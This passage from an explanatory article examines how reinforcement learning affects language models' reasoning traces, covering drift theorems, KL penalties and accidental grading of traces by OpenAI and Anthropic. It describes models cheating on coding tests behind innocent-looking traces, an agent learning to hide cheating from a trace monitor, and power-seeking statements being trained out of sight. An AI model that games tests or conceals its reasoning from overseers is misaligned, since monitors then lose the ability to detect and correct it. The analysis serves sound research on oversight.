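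Reversing the direction also changes the theorems. With a finite number of possible outputs, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,P)$ can't exceed the surprisal of the least likely output under $P$. Drift would therefore have a limit under RLVR too, although for long traces that limit could be many thousands of nats. The third theorem would fail. If people get the answer right half the time, a model that wrote only what people write when they are right, in the same proportions, would always be right with a drift of only 0.69 nats.

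### Better answers after the same traces

Even with the original direction, the third theorem doesn't require the wording of the traces to change. Suppose people get the right answer 80% of the time. The model writes exactly the same mix of traces as they do, but gives the right answer more often, whatever the trace:

| Correct answers | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.43 |
| 99.99% | 1.34 |
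| 99.9999% | 2.26 |
| 100% | infinite |

The reward keeps rising with drift, as the theorem requires. But capping drift at 1.34 nats would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and nothing in the trace would look different. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they haven't established how steep this trade-off is in practice, and they haven't yet tested the third theorem experimentally.

They also recognise that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that this still counts as language drift. On a very hard problem, people mostly write mistaken reasoning followed by a wrong answer. They argue that if a model writes the same reasoning and then gives the right answer, the reasoning must have come to mean something else.

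This reply is persuasive in some cases. If a model wrote "2 − 25 = 23" and then reliably used 23 correctly, it would be reasonable to conclude that the minus sign no longer had its usual meaning. But there are other explanations for a right answer after a wrong trace. The model might have worked out the answer without using the trace, which would make the trace unfaithful without giving it a new meaning. People also sometimes slip at the last step, so a model could complete "102 + 9 =" with 111 more reliably than they do without having changed the meaning of anything.

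The reply also assumes the mix of traces stays the same. On a hard problem, the model could instead write the rare human solutions that are correct. That would count as drift, but a person could have written every trace and another person could follow it.

Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers must accept increasing drift if they want RLVR to keep advancing the most capable models. They cite R1's language reward as consistent evidence, but the slight loss on coding tests that came with it is a weak basis for this conclusion. Their theorems show that perfect reward is incompatible with a cap on their measure of drift, but not that better models must write less readable traces.

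### What low divergence shows once a model has trained for it

A KL penalty usually covers the trace as well as the answer, so it affects what a model discloses even if no grader reads the trace. Suppose a reference model occasionally cheats on coding tests and writes an innocent-looking trace in nine out of ten of those cases. Suppose also that cheating earns the same reward whether or not the trace mentions it. At the optimum, the trained model cheats more often, but nine out of ten of its cheating attempts still have innocent-looking traces. If the reference model had usually admitted to cheating, the penalty would have preserved that habit instead. An overseer can't tell from the divergence which of these has happened.

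Putting direct pressure on traces is riskier. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues, an agent trained this way learned to cheat without mentioning it. They suggest that developers may have to accept slightly weaker or more expensive models in return for leaving the traces alone, a trade-off they call a "monitorability tax". In principle, a text can match a reference distribution and still carry content that its ordinary meaning doesn't reveal.

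Some developers shape the style of traces before reinforcement learning begins. To make R1's first SFT examples, DeepSeek had people rewrite R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, used a language model to produce more in that style, and had people check the results. As a result, R1 writes "I" more often, whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. DeepSeek warns that readers may trust this style more than they should, because it mostly reflects its engineers' choices. Many reference models would assign high probability to R1's fluent traces, but fluency is poor evidence that a trace describes how the model reached its answer.

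Research from 2026 adds evidence that ordinary-looking traces can omit reasoning. Sullivan and Koller cite Boppana and colleagues on "performative" traces, in which a model settles on an answer early and then writes reasoning that resembles its training examples. They also cite *Not all LLM reasoning is visible in the chain-of-thought*, by Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda. GPT-6 Astra gave an example when it described sunlight on a desk and then answered a history question correctly. Each of these failures can occur without raising the perplexity of the trace.

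### Accidentally graded traces

Developers can put pressure on traces without intending to. OpenAI built a system to detect this, ran it on past training runs, and found that some of the language models grading its recent models' outputs had also seen the traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's account.

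OpenAI concluded that the grading probably did little damage. Giving the grader the trace had no easily measurable effect on its scores. OpenAI's measure of how well a monitor can work from the traces also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on this measure, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately put pressure on traces, nearly always with more affected samples than in any released model, and the properties it measured didn't change much.

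Redwood Research mostly agrees. Its reviewer writes that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader marks down only those traces, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stays the same. The reviewer puts the chance that the grading suppressed this or other worrying statements at roughly 3%.

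Such cases would make up 15 in every million attempts (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). OpenAI's comparison of graders was too coarse to detect an effect that small. Two graders without access to the trace might disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions differ, so a 1% effect from access to the trace could go unnoticed. Even a tiny share of a frontier training run may involve more reinforcement learning than most published experiments on how quickly traces become less informative.

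Comparison with a frozen reference model would be no better at detecting this change. If 0.1% of a model's traces contain a certain kind of statement and training removes them all, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$ is about 0.001 nats for the whole trace. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$ is more sensitive to things a model has stopped writing, but it is still only about 0.006 nats if training instead leaves the statement in one trace in a million. Over 10,000 tokens, either figure would be too small to distinguish from noise.

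The damage might also be limited because, as Redwood Research expects, a model affected like this would probably still reveal harmful actions in its traces when it took them. The grading would mainly have removed early evidence that the model had bad goals. The review also covers two other influences on traces that may matter more than the grading. OpenAI sometimes trains models by SFT on the outputs of earlier models, which can pass on those models' habits, and training on final outputs alone can change how a model writes its traces.

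Anthropic has made the same mistake on a larger scale, exposing traces in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research discussed that case in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, published before OpenAI's disclosure. Redwood noted that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on monitoring traces, and praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own traces free of such pressure, partly because models such as o3 described their intention to misbehave so openly.
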